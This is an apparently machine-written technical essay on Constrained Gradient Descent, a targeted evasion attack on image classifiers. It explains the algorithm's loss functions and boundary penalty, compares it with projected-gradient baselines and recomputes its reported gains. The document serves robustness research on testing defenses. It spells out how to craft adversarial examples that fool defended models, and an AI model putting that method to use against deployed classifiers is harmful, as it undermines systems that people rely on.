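# Constrained Gradient Descent: the evasion attack of Lin, Lucas, Bauer, Reiter and Sharif (ICML 2022)

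## How attacks on image classifiers work and how they test a defense

Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD) finds small changes to an image that make a neural network assign the image to a class the attacker has chosen. Weiran Lin, Keane Lucas and Lujo Bauer of Carnegie Mellon University, Michael Reiter of Duke University and Mahmood Sharif of Tel Aviv University presented it in *Constrained Gradient Descent* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022. CGD is based on an older attack, projected gradient descent, and differs from it mainly in the formula that measures how far the attacker is from success and in how it keeps the changed image close to the original.

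An image classifier turns the colour values of an image into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the model's prediction. An evasion attack makes a small change to an input while the model is in use, to cause a wrong classification. If it succeeds, the changed input is called an adversarial example. The change can be too small to see. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, could make a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, predict any class they chose by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel.

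### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A defense that works against one kind of attacker may be useless against another. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues therefore treat a threat model (a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities) as part of any defense.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the wrong class the attacker chose. If the attacker wants a cat classified as a truck and the model predicts "dog", the targeted attack has failed. Some attackers benefit from only one kind of error, such as a malware author who needs a malicious program classified as harmless. CGD is primarily a targeted attack, and its success rate is the share of images for which it finds an adversarial example within the permitted distance that the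 model assigns to the chosen class.

Lin and colleagues assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how much each logit would rise or fall if one colour value changed slightly. This assumption deliberately favours the attacker. Carlini and colleagues defend it with an old rule from cryptography, that security should not depend on hiding the design. They add that a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows less, though the reverse does not hold.

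The capability is a distance limit, ε, on the largest change to any colour value:

$$\ell_\infty(x, x') = \max_{i,j,k} |x_{i,j,k} - x'_{i,j,k}| \le \varepsilon$$

Here *i* and *j* give a pixel's position and *k* selects its red, green or blue value. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 8/255, about 0.031. A value of 0.50 may move between about 0.469 and 0.531. A value of 0.01 may rise to about 0.041 but can fall only to 0. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change every value in the image by up to ε at once. Image files store colours in steps of 1/255, and Lin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the image still fools the model after rounding to those steps.

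Carlini and colleagues admit that distance limits of this sort poorly match real threats. They still defend using them, arguing that a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

### Projected gradient descent

Finding an adversarial example under these rules is a search problem. Even a tiny picture from CIFAR10, a standard dataset of photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values, far too many to try in combination. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, promoted as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone, takes small steps in a promising direction instead. The attacker chooses a loss function *L*, a single number that falls as the model comes closer to predicting the target class *t*, and then repeats one update:

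$$x'_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x'_n - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(x'_n, t))\big)$$

The search usually starts from a random point within the distance limit. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. Run the current image through the model and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient, plus or minus, and discard its size.
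4. Move every colour value by the step size α in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Clip: cut every change that exceeds ε back to ε, and every value outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it.

With α = 0.01, three steps can move the earlier example's value from 0.50 to 0.53 if its gradient keeps the same sign. A fourth step would move it to 0.54, but clipping reduces it to 0.531, where it stays until the sign flips. In an untargeted attack, the attacker measures the loss against the true class and raises it instead of lowering it. In both versions, the loss doesn't reflect the clipping that follows, and CGD's penalty addresses this gap.

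PGD's results depend heavily on the step size α. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) criticized PGD for keeping the step size fixed regardless of how many iterations remain or whether progress has stalled. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range in one move. At set checkpoints (iterations 22, 41, 57 and so on in a run of 100), it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint improved the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image so far. Every update also carries over a quarter of the previous move, which is called momentum. The user sets only the number of iterations.

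Croce and Hein ran untargeted attacks on 43 defended models and found that changing the loss function lowered accuracy more than improving the step sizes did. With the cross-entropy loss, the models' average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD, which adapts its step sizes. When they kept Auto-PGD but replaced cross-entropy with a loss function of their own, the average fell to 48.53%.

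### Three loss functions

Lin and colleagues compare their work with three earlier losses. The signs of these losses differ between papers, so each is written here so that a lower value is better for the attacker. $Z_t$ is the logit of the target class and $Z_y$ is the logit of the true class. $P_t$ is the probability the model gives the target class, which is $e^{Z_t}$ divided by the sum of $e^{Z_i}$ over all classes.

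The cross-entropy (CE) loss is the one that most classifiers use in training:

$$L_{CE} = -\log P_t = -Z_t + \log \sum_i e^{Z_i}$$

It rewards a higher probability for the target class, and goes on rewarding it after the target has taken the lead. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss is simpler:

$$L_{CW} = -Z_t + \max_{i \neq t} Z_i$$

It rewards closing the gap between the target and its strongest rival, and it drops below zero exactly when the target becomes the prediction. The Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss is Croce and Hein's own:

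$$L_{DLR} = \frac{Z_y - Z_t}{Z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(Z_{\pi_3} + Z_{\pi_4})}$$

The numerator rewards a higher logit for the target class than for the true class. The denominator measures the spread among the top logits, where $Z_{\pi_1}$, $Z_{\pi_3}$ and $Z_{\pi_4}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest.

An invented model with four classes makes the differences visible. The image shows a cat and the attacker wants "frog".

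| | Cat (true) | Dog | Frog (target) | Ship | CE | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.41 | 2.00 | 0.57 |
| Partway through | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.00 | −0.33 |

Partway through the attack, the score for "frog" has passed the score for "cat" and the DLR loss is negative, but the classifier now predicts "dog", so the attack has not succeeded. The CW loss is correctly still positive. But it includes only one competing class at a time, a weakness that Lin and colleagues' Minimal Difference (MD) loss addresses.

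The division in the DLR loss keeps it from depending on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the model's predictions and the DLR loss unchanged, but makes the CW loss ten times larger. Large logits can make the untargeted CE loss useless to an attacker, because the probability of the true class gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR10 defense where this happened at almost every colour value. Auto-PGD with the CE loss only reduced its accuracy from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%. The targeted CE loss is less prone to this problem, at least when the attacker computes it directly from the logits, because its gradient fades only once the target's own probability nears 1.

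### The Carlini-Wagner attack and the CW loss

The abbreviation "CW" covers two different things in this literature, and confusing them makes the results of Lin and colleagues easy to misread. The original Carlini-Wagner attack, which appeared at a security conference in 2017, is a complete optimization method. It has no fixed distance limit. It searches for the smallest change δ that produces the target class, by minimizing

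$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\ 0\big)$$

The first term penalizes distance, the second penalizes failure to reach the target class, and $c$ sets the balance between them. If $c$ is too small, the image hardly changes and keeps its class. If $c$ is too large, the search reaches the target class quickly but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to find a good value, running up to 10,000 optimization steps for each value they tried.

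They had trouble with the ℓ∞ distance because it measures only the largest change, which leaves the others free to grow. They replaced it with a penalty on every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time the search brought all changes below it. Lin and colleagues cite this attack as evidence that an optimizer can learn to keep its changes small, which is the idea behind their own penalty.

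The CW loss is only the formula inside *f*, without the cut-off at zero. An attacker can use it in PGD, with a fixed limit and clipping, as Mądry and colleagues did in 2017. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into those that work within a fixed limit, such as PGD, and those that seek the smallest change, such as the original Carlini-Wagner attack. Researchers judge the first group by success rate and the second by the typical size of the change. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, "CW" always means Auto-PGD with the CW loss, and the original attack is not among their baselines.

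### Adversarial training, and why weak attacks flatter defenses

Mądry and colleagues used PGD for defense as well as attack. Adversarial training means training a model on correctly labelled adversarial examples, and they wrote it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is an untargeted attack, which looks for the permitted change that increases the model's loss the most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights θ to reduce the loss on the changed image. For CIFAR10, the network was trained on images altered by seven PGD steps. This lowered its accuracy on unaltered test images to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255, it classified 45.8% of test images correctly.

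That last figure is a robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the model. The same network scored 50.0% against PGD with seven steps instead of 20.

Ideally, a test would count the inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is intractable in general. An adversarial example proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, but an attack examines only some of the permitted changes and can miss an example that exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weaker attack makes the defense look better. An attack that targets a single wrong class gives an even looser bound, since on CIFAR10 it leaves the other eight wrong classes untried.

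Testing with a weak attack can make a defense look much more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used a stronger attack to reduce a CIFAR10 defense's accuracy from the 75% in its original evaluation to below 10%. The defense had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Defenses often do this by making the gradients that attacks like PGD follow less useful.

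Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test against this kind of mistake. It combines Auto-PGD with the CE loss, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, FAB, which seeks the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 defended models, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Adversarially trained models remained far more robust than most of the broken ones. This group included four of the defenses that Lin and colleagues later attacked, which lost between 2.5 and 5.7 points.

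RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and it also provides a library of the models. It fixes ε at 8/255 for CIFAR10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 98 models on RobustBench's CIFAR10 list for the ℓ∞ distance. RobustBench's founders promised to replace AutoAttack if a new attack that needs no tuning consistently beat it on a wide set of models with a similar amount of computation.

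## How Constrained Gradient Descent works

Lin and colleagues designed CGD after studying the failures of its strongest competitor, Auto-PGD with the CW loss. They first ran Auto-PGD for 100 iterations with each of the three older losses. The CW loss did best on six of their seven CIFAR10 models and on ImageNet, but it still failed on some images, so they looked at individual runs to find out why.

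### Two rivals taking turns

In the plotted run, the attacker wants a CIFAR10 image classified as horse (class 7). Over the last 40 iterations, the highest-scoring class alternates between ship (class 8) and truck (class 9) and is never horse.

This happens because the CW loss includes only the highest logit among the non-target classes. While "ship" has the highest, the attack lowers it and ignores "truck". Both logits depend on the same pixels, so a change that lowers one can raise the other. Once "truck" has the highest logit, the attack lowers that instead, and "ship" rises again.

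To see how common this was, Lin and colleagues attacked 512 CIFAR10 images at 320 distance limits, from 0.1/255 to 32/255. In each run, they counted how often the prediction switched to the same class before the attack succeeded or ran out of iterations. The prediction switched to the same class at least ten times at one or more distance limits for 226 images on a model they label DSL+20, and for 265 on another, WRK20.

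An image counts toward these large shares (44% and 52%) if the switching happened at even one of the 320 limits. It counts even if the attack went on to succeed, so the shares aren't failure rates.

### The Minimal Difference loss

The Minimal Difference (MD) loss adds up the lead of every class that scores above the target:

$$L_{MD} = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(Z_i + \delta - Z_t)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a class that already scores below the target adds nothing to the loss. Here δ is a constant, 10⁻¹⁵, unrelated to the image change δ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. It keeps the loss above zero when another class exactly ties with the target. It probably matters little in practice, because adding 10⁻¹⁵ to a logit of ordinary size changes nothing in the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks.

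Suppose the target has a logit of 2.0 and two rivals have 2.6 and 2.5. The CW loss is 2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6. The MD loss is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Their gradients push on different logits:

| Loss | Value | Rival at 2.6 | Rival at 2.5 | Target at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 0.6 | down | no push | up |
| MD | 1.1 | down | down | up, twice as hard |

Suppose a change to the pixels would lower the first rival's score by 0.1 and raise the second's by 0.1. According to the gradient of the CW loss, this change would reduce the loss, because the gradient includes only the first rival. But the rivals would swap places, leaving the CW loss at 0.6. In the MD loss the two effects cancel, so the change would not lower it. The attack can lower the MD loss only by raising the target's score or lowering the rivals' combined score.

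That makes the alternation less likely, but one rival can still rise if another falls by more. When Lin and colleagues repeated their count with the MD loss, they found significantly less alternation at 203 of the 320 distance limits on DSL+20 and at 309 of 320 on WRK20. Auto-PGD also found more adversarial examples with the MD loss than with any of the three older losses.

If only one rival scores above the target, the two losses differ only by δ and have the same gradient. In the earlier example with the cat and the frog, "cat" (6) and "dog" (5) both score above "frog" (4) before the attack, so the CW loss is 2 and the MD loss is 3. Partway through, only "dog" is ahead and both losses are 1. The MD loss can therefore help only while at least two classes are ahead of the target, which should happen more often with ImageNet's 1,000 classes than with CIFAR10's ten.

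The cross-entropy loss also pushes down several rivals at once, but it pushes each in proportion to its probability. Before the attack on the cat image, it pushes "cat" about 2.7 times as hard as "dog", while the MD loss pushes them equally. Unlike cross-entropy, the MD loss stops pushing once the target ranks first, so from then on only the second half of CGD's loss determines the gradient.

### The case against clipping

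The MD loss works with any gradient attack, including one that clips. CGD's other change is to stop clipping the working image, the version that the attack carries from one iteration to the next.

Lin and colleagues argue that because the loss in PGD doesn't account for clipping, its gradient may point toward images outside the distance limit, while the adversarial examples inside the limit lie in another direction. Clipping then cancels part of each step, and the rest of the step may not bring the image closer to being classified as the target class.

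Carlini and Wagner raised a related concern in 2016 that clipping changes the image between steps and optimizers with momentum don't account for the change.

The argument is plausible but not conclusive. If the steps in plain PGD are very small, clipping can't make a step raise the loss, because each colour value that still moves lowers the loss by itself. Any problem must come from larger steps, like those Auto-PGD starts with, where the effects of the separate changes no longer simply add up.

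Lin and colleagues are also a bit harsh in calling clipping "ad hoc". *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that clipping is a true projection onto the set of permitted images. It gives the nearest image that satisfies both the distance limit and the colour range. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) still describes PGD, with its sign steps and projection, as a strong approach under this distance limit.

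Carlini and Wagner's experiment gives clipping some support. They compared three ways of keeping colour values between 0 and 1 while searching for the smallest change to images of handwritten digits. With the CW loss and random target classes, all three always succeeded. The average change was 3.41 with clipping after each step, 3.47 with a change of variables that made clipping unnecessary, and 4.11 with clipping built into the loss. But the colour range is a much looser constraint than a limit of 8/255 around every value, so the result may not hold for CGD.

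### The boundary loss

In place of clipping, CGD adds a penalty for leaving the permitted range. The range for each colour value is fixed before the attack starts:

$$\text{upper} = \min(x + \varepsilon,\ 1), \qquad \text{lower} = \max(x - \varepsilon,\ 0)$$

The overrun is how far the current value x′ lies outside that range:

$$\text{Overrun}(x') = \mathrm{ReLU}(x' - \text{upper}) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{lower} - x')$$

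A value can't be above its upper bound and below its lower bound at once, so at most one of the two terms is positive. The boundary loss is the sum of the squared overruns over all colour values in the image:

$$L_{bnd} = \sum_{i,j,k} \text{Overrun}_{i,j,k}(x')^2$$

Squaring makes the pull back toward the limit proportional to the overrun. CGD then minimizes a weighted total:

$$L = w \cdot L_{MD} + (1-w) \cdot L_{bnd}$$

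With ε = 8/255, a colour value that starts at 0.50 has an upper bound of about 0.5314. If the attack moves it to 0.55, PGD cuts it back to 0.5314 at once. CGD leaves it at 0.55 and records an overrun of 0.0186, which adds 0.00035 to the boundary loss. The derivative of that loss is twice the overrun, 0.037, which pulls the value downward.

Whether the value actually comes back depends on how much the attack gains by keeping it there. If *g* is the rate at which the MD loss falls as this value rises, the two pulls balance at

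$$\text{Overrun} = \frac{w}{2(1-w)} \cdot g$$

CGD starts with w = 0.1. If *g* is 0.335, the balance point is 0.55 and the value stays there. Halving w to 0.05 moves the balance point to 0.540, and halving it again moves it to 0.536. As with squared penalties in general, the balance point never quite reaches the limit of 0.5314 while the MD loss still pulls outward. Once the target class takes the lead, the MD loss stops pulling, and the boundary loss moves the image back toward the permitted range until another class overtakes the target.

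### The algorithm step by step

The attack begins by adding a random number between −1 and 1 to every colour value and clipping the result to its permitted range. When ε is 8/255, about 97% of the random numbers are larger than ε in magnitude, so almost every value starts at an edge of its range.

Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. At set checkpoints, halve the threshold, which is a distance beyond the permitted range.
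2. Run the working image through the model and compute the MD loss and the boundary loss.
3. If even one colour value overruns by more than the threshold, halve w.
4. Compute the gradient of the weighted total.
5. In the first iteration, move every colour value by ε in the direction that lowers the loss, using only the sign of the gradient, and clip. In every later iteration, let an optimizer called Adam choose the moves, and don't clip.
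6. Make a copy of the working image, round it to steps of 1/255 and clip it. If the model assigns the copy to the target class, return the copy and stop.

The first step is essentially a PGD step, just large enough to return a value from either limit to its original colour. A value that starts at its upper limit stays there if the gradient step is upward, and returns to its original colour if the step is downward. The reverse holds at the lower limit. This one step therefore undoes nearly all the random changes that were in the wrong direction.

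After that, CGD does not clip the working image during the search, so the image can leave the permitted range. It may even contain colour values below 0 or above 1, which no image file can store but the model can still process. CGD always clips the copy in step 6, so every adversarial example it returns is within the distance limit.

CGD computes its gradients at an unclipped working image, which may exceed the attacker's perturbation limit. Either this image or its clipped copy can fool the model when the other doesn't. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also keeps an unclipped set of changes, but computes the gradient at the clipped image. CGD is instead designed to bring the two images together by the last iteration, because clipping hardly affects the logits once the working image is close to the limit.

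Lin and colleagues use a shrinking threshold because they found that attacks could get stuck with most colour values inside the permitted range and a few far outside it. With the threshold, a single stray value is enough to halve w, which strengthens the pull back into the range. The threshold only determines when w changes. The penalty always begins at the edge of the permitted range, unlike in Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack, where the threshold marks where the penalty begins.

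For each model, Lin and colleagues searched over starting thresholds from 0.5ε to 9ε, starting weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and halving intervals from 5 to 30 iterations. A starting weight of 0.1 and a halving interval of 15 iterations worked best for every model. The best starting threshold was 8ε for the ImageNet defense, 5ε for DSL+20 and 1.5ε for the other six CIFAR10 models.

The table converts these thresholds into colour steps of 1/255, assuming ε = 8/255 and checkpoints at iterations 15, 30 and so on.

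| Starting threshold | Start | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5ε | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 5ε | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 8ε | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Rounding removes any overrun of less than half a colour step, because the original colours and ε are both whole numbers of steps. With a starting threshold of 1.5ε, the threshold falls below half a step at iteration 75. Any overrun still within the threshold then rounds back to the limit, so clipping doesn't change it. With a starting threshold of 8ε, a colour value can initially move 72 steps from the original, more than a quarter of the full colour range, before w changes.

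### How much Adam uses the size of the gradient

Lin and colleagues' second reason for replacing PGD's update is that it discards the size of the gradient, which carries information about how much a move would help. Moving every value by the same amount can also push the image needlessly far past the limit. To their knowledge, earlier gradient attacks for the ℓ∞ distance had used only the gradient's sign, sometimes with momentum. This overlooks Carlini and Wagner, who used Adam almost exclusively and whose three attacks included one for ℓ∞.

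Adam is a standard optimizer for training neural networks, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. For each colour value it keeps a running average of the gradient, *m*, and a running average of the squared gradient, *v*. After correcting both for having started at zero, it moves the value by

$$-\alpha \cdot \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division removes much of the size information. Kingma and Ba show that multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves the step unchanged, and that steps rarely exceed α by much. If one colour value has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001, both move by α each time, just as they would in PGD. Adam's very first step is exactly a sign step, since both averages then contain only one gradient.

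The difference appears when a gradient changes over time. If it is 1 in one iteration and −1 in the next, PGD moves the colour value forward by α and then all the way back. Adam, with Kingma and Ba's default settings, moves it back by only about 5% of α. If the second gradient is −0.2 instead, PGD still reverses completely, while Adam keeps moving the value in the original direction by about half of α. So the size of a gradient affects Adam's move mainly relative to earlier gradients for the same colour value, and Adam doesn't give larger moves to the colour values that matter most overall.

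That is still useful near the limit, where the boundary loss can flip the sign of a gradient from one iteration to the next. But it makes the claim "uses gradient magnitude" weaker than it sounds. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* makes the connection explicit by treating the sign step as a gradient divided by its own current size, and replaces that size with one accumulated over many steps.

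With Adam, halving w also slows changes to colour values inside their permitted range. These values have no boundary penalty, so their gradients come entirely from the MD loss, multiplied by w. After w halves, the new gradients are small compared with those still in Adam's long-running average, so Adam takes smaller steps. The algorithm never raises w again, so if values outside their range trigger many halvings early in a run, they can slow the search for the target class across the whole image.

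### The problem of choosing the weight

A well-known weakness of attacks with penalties is that someone has to choose the weight. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best value of the weighting constant in the original Carlini-Wagner attack ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on images of handwritten digits, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed higher values than ordinary ones. Rony and colleagues also noted that penalty methods tend to converge slowly.

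Their solution was the opposite of CGD's. They dropped the penalty and projected the image after every step onto a sphere around the original, shrinking the sphere when the attack succeeded and enlarging it when it failed. For untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, their method took less than ten minutes, compared with more than 35 hours for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and was better at finding small changes.

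This counts against the idea that a penalty is inherently better than projection. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change, while CGD only has to stay within a fixed limit. As Rony and colleagues pointed out in 2018, the fixed limit is the easier case, and projection handles it directly. Lin and colleagues could have used projection but chose a penalty, so they have to justify that choice with results.

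CGD's schedule avoids the most serious part of the weight problem by adjusting w for each image separately. It starts with a fairly permissive w and lowers it during the run only if the image moves too far outside the limit. The clipped copy also ensures that a poor w can't make the attack return an image outside the limit, though it can still make the attack fail.

The user still has to choose the starting threshold, and the best settings differ by a factor of more than five between models. Lin and colleagues defend tuning it for each model by arguing that a white-box attacker is free to do so. That's fair for an attacker, but it gives up one of Auto-PGD's main attractions, that the user sets only the number of iterations. Someone testing a new defense with CGD has to run another grid search or accept a setting that may make the attack too weak.

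Rony, Granger and colleagues had already published a more automatic method in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020). It adjusts the penalty weight at every iteration, raising it while the image violates the constraint and lowering it once the image satisfies it. Their attack minimizes the distance under the constraint that the image is misclassified, the reverse of CGD's arrangement. They found that the weight spiked when they updated it this often, which made the search unstable, so they smoothed it with a running average. CGD's weight is simpler and can't spike in this way, but it can't recover if it falls too far.

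## The test against nine adversarially trained models

Lin and colleagues tested whether CGD improves on Auto-PGD by running five attacks on the same images with the same target classes: Auto-PGD with the CE, DLR, CW and MD losses, and CGD. Each attack had 100 iterations, Auto-PGD's default. Auto-PGD with the MD loss uses the same loss function as CGD but still clips, so its results help show how much of CGD's gain comes from the loss.

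### Models, distance limits and targets

Seven of the models classify CIFAR10 images and come from RobustBench. Lin and colleagues chose models that ranked highly there, had code in the PyTorch machine-learning library and fitted into the 11 gigabytes of memory on their graphics cards. The labels combine the initials of a defense's authors with the year, so WRK20 is the work of Wong, Rice and Kolter from 2020. The defenses differ in their training losses, their use of extra data and whether they remove some of the network's weights, but all use adversarial training. Lin and colleagues left out other kinds of defense because attackers had already broken most of them or because they don't suit this distance limit.

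The other two models classify ImageNet photographs. Both come from SIE+20, one trained with a distance limit of 4/255 and the other with 8/255. Lin and colleagues attacked each model at the limit used in its training.

The CIFAR10 models were all trained with a limit of 8/255, but Lin and colleagues attacked them at both 8/255 and 16/255. Carlini and colleagues advise attackers to stay within the limits a defense was designed for. They write that showing a defense fails beyond those limits is useful research but does not break the defense. Lin and colleagues had precedents for using 16/255, and it's a reasonable way to compare attacks. But their main chart for CIFAR10 shows only the 16/255 results, and the results at 8/255, the limit RobustBench uses, are in an appendix.

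Lin et al. chose each target at random from the classes other than the true one, by adding a random offset to the true class's number and wrapping around after the last class. On CIFAR10 they drew one target per image, which gives about 111 images for each of the 90 possible pairs of true and target class. ImageNet has 999,000 such pairs but only 50,000 test images, so they drew five targets per image. Some pairs are much easier to attack than others. For example, making a model mistake an African crocodile for an American alligator takes a smaller change to the image than making it mistake the crocodile for a thunder snake.

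They also repeated every attack from several random starting points:

| | Models | Limits per model | Starting points | Targets per image | Sets | Attempts per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 7 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 280 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50,000 |

Each set covers the whole test set, including images that the model misclassifies without any attack. Subtracting a success rate from 100% therefore doesn't give a robust accuracy.

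All five attacks had to pass the same rounding check. Lin and colleagues also tried using the gradient to decide whether to round up or down. On CIFAR10 at 16/255, this took 8.9–13.1% more time, raised the number of successes by at most 0.04% and did not change the attacks' ranking.

All the competitors are versions of Auto-PGD, though the abstract describes them as "state-of-the-art attacks". The test omits plain PGD, which probably matters little, because Croce and Hein had found that Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 to 37 of 43 models, depending on the loss. The test also omits the full AutoAttack ensemble, but that ensemble looks for any wrong class, so it would not have been a natural competitor in a test with one chosen target.

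The experiments leave out the original Carlini-Wagner attack, which is a bigger gap. Without that comparison, they can't show whether CGD's penalty improves on Carlini and Wagner's.

### Relative and absolute gains

According to the abstract, CGD is more successful than the earlier attacks by 0.9–4.2% on CIFAR10 and 8.6–13.6% on ImageNet. These percentages are relative. If an earlier attack succeeds on 1,000 images and CGD succeeds on 1,030, the gain is 3%, whether the test had 2,000 images or 50,000. An earlier version of the abstract had the word "relatively" before each range, but the published version leaves it out, so it's easy to mistake the figures for percentage points.

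Lin and colleagues don't list the number of successes for every attack, but readers can calculate most of them. The paper gives the weakest attack's average number of successes on each CIFAR10 model and, for each pair of attacks, the number of images on which one succeeded and the other failed. On DSL+20 at 16/255, CGD succeeded on 308 images where Auto-PGD with the CE loss failed, and Auto-PGD succeeded on 164 where CGD failed, so CGD fooled the model on 144 more images.

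The same subtraction for the other attacks gives these average counts on DSL+20 at 16/255:

| Attack | Successes per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 5,997 |
| Auto-PGD, CW loss | 6,094 |
| Auto-PGD, CE loss | 6,261 |
| Auto-PGD, MD loss | 6,370 |
| CGD | 6,405 |

CGD raised the success rate from 62.6% with the best earlier loss to 64.1%. That is 1.4 percentage points, or 2.3% in relative terms.

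In the main text, Lin and colleagues give a higher range for CIFAR10 at 16/255, with CGD 1.2–5.1% ahead of the best earlier version of Auto-PGD. The 5.1% matches CGD's lead over the CW loss on DSL+20 (6,405 against 6,094), but the best earlier loss on this model was CE, which CGD beat by the 2.3% given above.

Across all seven CIFAR10 models and both limits, the calculated gains over the best earlier loss range from 1.1% to 3.6% in relative terms and from 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points in absolute terms. The two measures can rank the results differently. The largest relative gain, 3.6% on HLM19 at 8/255, is only 39 images in 10,000, or 0.39 percentage points.

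The contrast is much sharper on ImageNet, where the largest percentage gains in the abstract correspond to the smallest absolute gains. At 8/255, CGD succeeded on an average of 46 images that Auto-PGD with the CW loss missed, and missed 3 on which Auto-PGD succeeded. If this lead of 43 images is the reported gain of 13.6%, Auto-PGD succeeded on about 43 / 0.136 = 316 of 50,000 images, and CGD raised the success rate from about 0.63% to 0.72%. At 4/255, CGD succeeded on 14 more images than Auto-PGD, which succeeded on about 127.

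Both attacks failed on more than 99% of the attempts in this test. This is not surprising, since the attacker has to make a model trained to resist adversarial changes predict one random class out of 999. The relative gain is still meaningful because CGD finds the rare successful examples more often.

### How much comes from the loss

The next table uses the same pairwise figures to split CGD's gain into the part from the MD loss and the part from the rest of CGD. "MD loss" is the lead of Auto-PGD with the MD loss over the best earlier loss, and "rest of CGD" is CGD's further lead over Auto-PGD with the MD loss. All entries are averages per 10,000 images, calculated from published figures whose rounding can shift them by one or two.

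| Model | Best earlier loss, 8/255 | MD loss | Rest of CGD | Best earlier loss, 16/255 | MD loss | Rest of CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSL+20 | 2,461 | +11 | +59 | 6,261 | +110 | +34 |
| WRK20 | 1,633 | +30 | +22 | 6,233 | +88 | +49 |
| HLM19 | 1,080 | +35 | +5 | 4,698 | +80 | +16 |
| WZY+20 | 1,195 | +27 | +1 | 4,946 | +75 | +63 |
| SWM+20 | 1,166 | +29 | +5 | 4,816 | +28 | +28 |
| CRS+19 | 1,076 | +28 | +4 | 4,777 | +27 | +34 |
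| WXW20 | 998 | +27 | +8 | 3,976 | +27 | +47 |

Across the table, the MD loss accounts for a little over 60% of the total gain. On DSL+20 at 16/255, it accounts for about 110 of the 144 extra images. The main exception is the same model at 8/255, where the rest of CGD accounts for 59 of the 70 extra images.

At 8/255, the limit these defenses were trained for, the parts of CGD other than its loss add no more than eight successful attacks per 10,000 images on five of the seven models. This is weak support for the argument against clipping at that limit. The support is stronger at 16/255, where those parts add between 16 and 63 successful attacks, and add more than the loss does on CRS+19 and WXW20.

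On ImageNet, the MD loss accounts for about 38 of the 43 extra images at 8/255 and 11 of the 14 at 4/255. This fits the expectation that the MD loss helps most when there are many classes.

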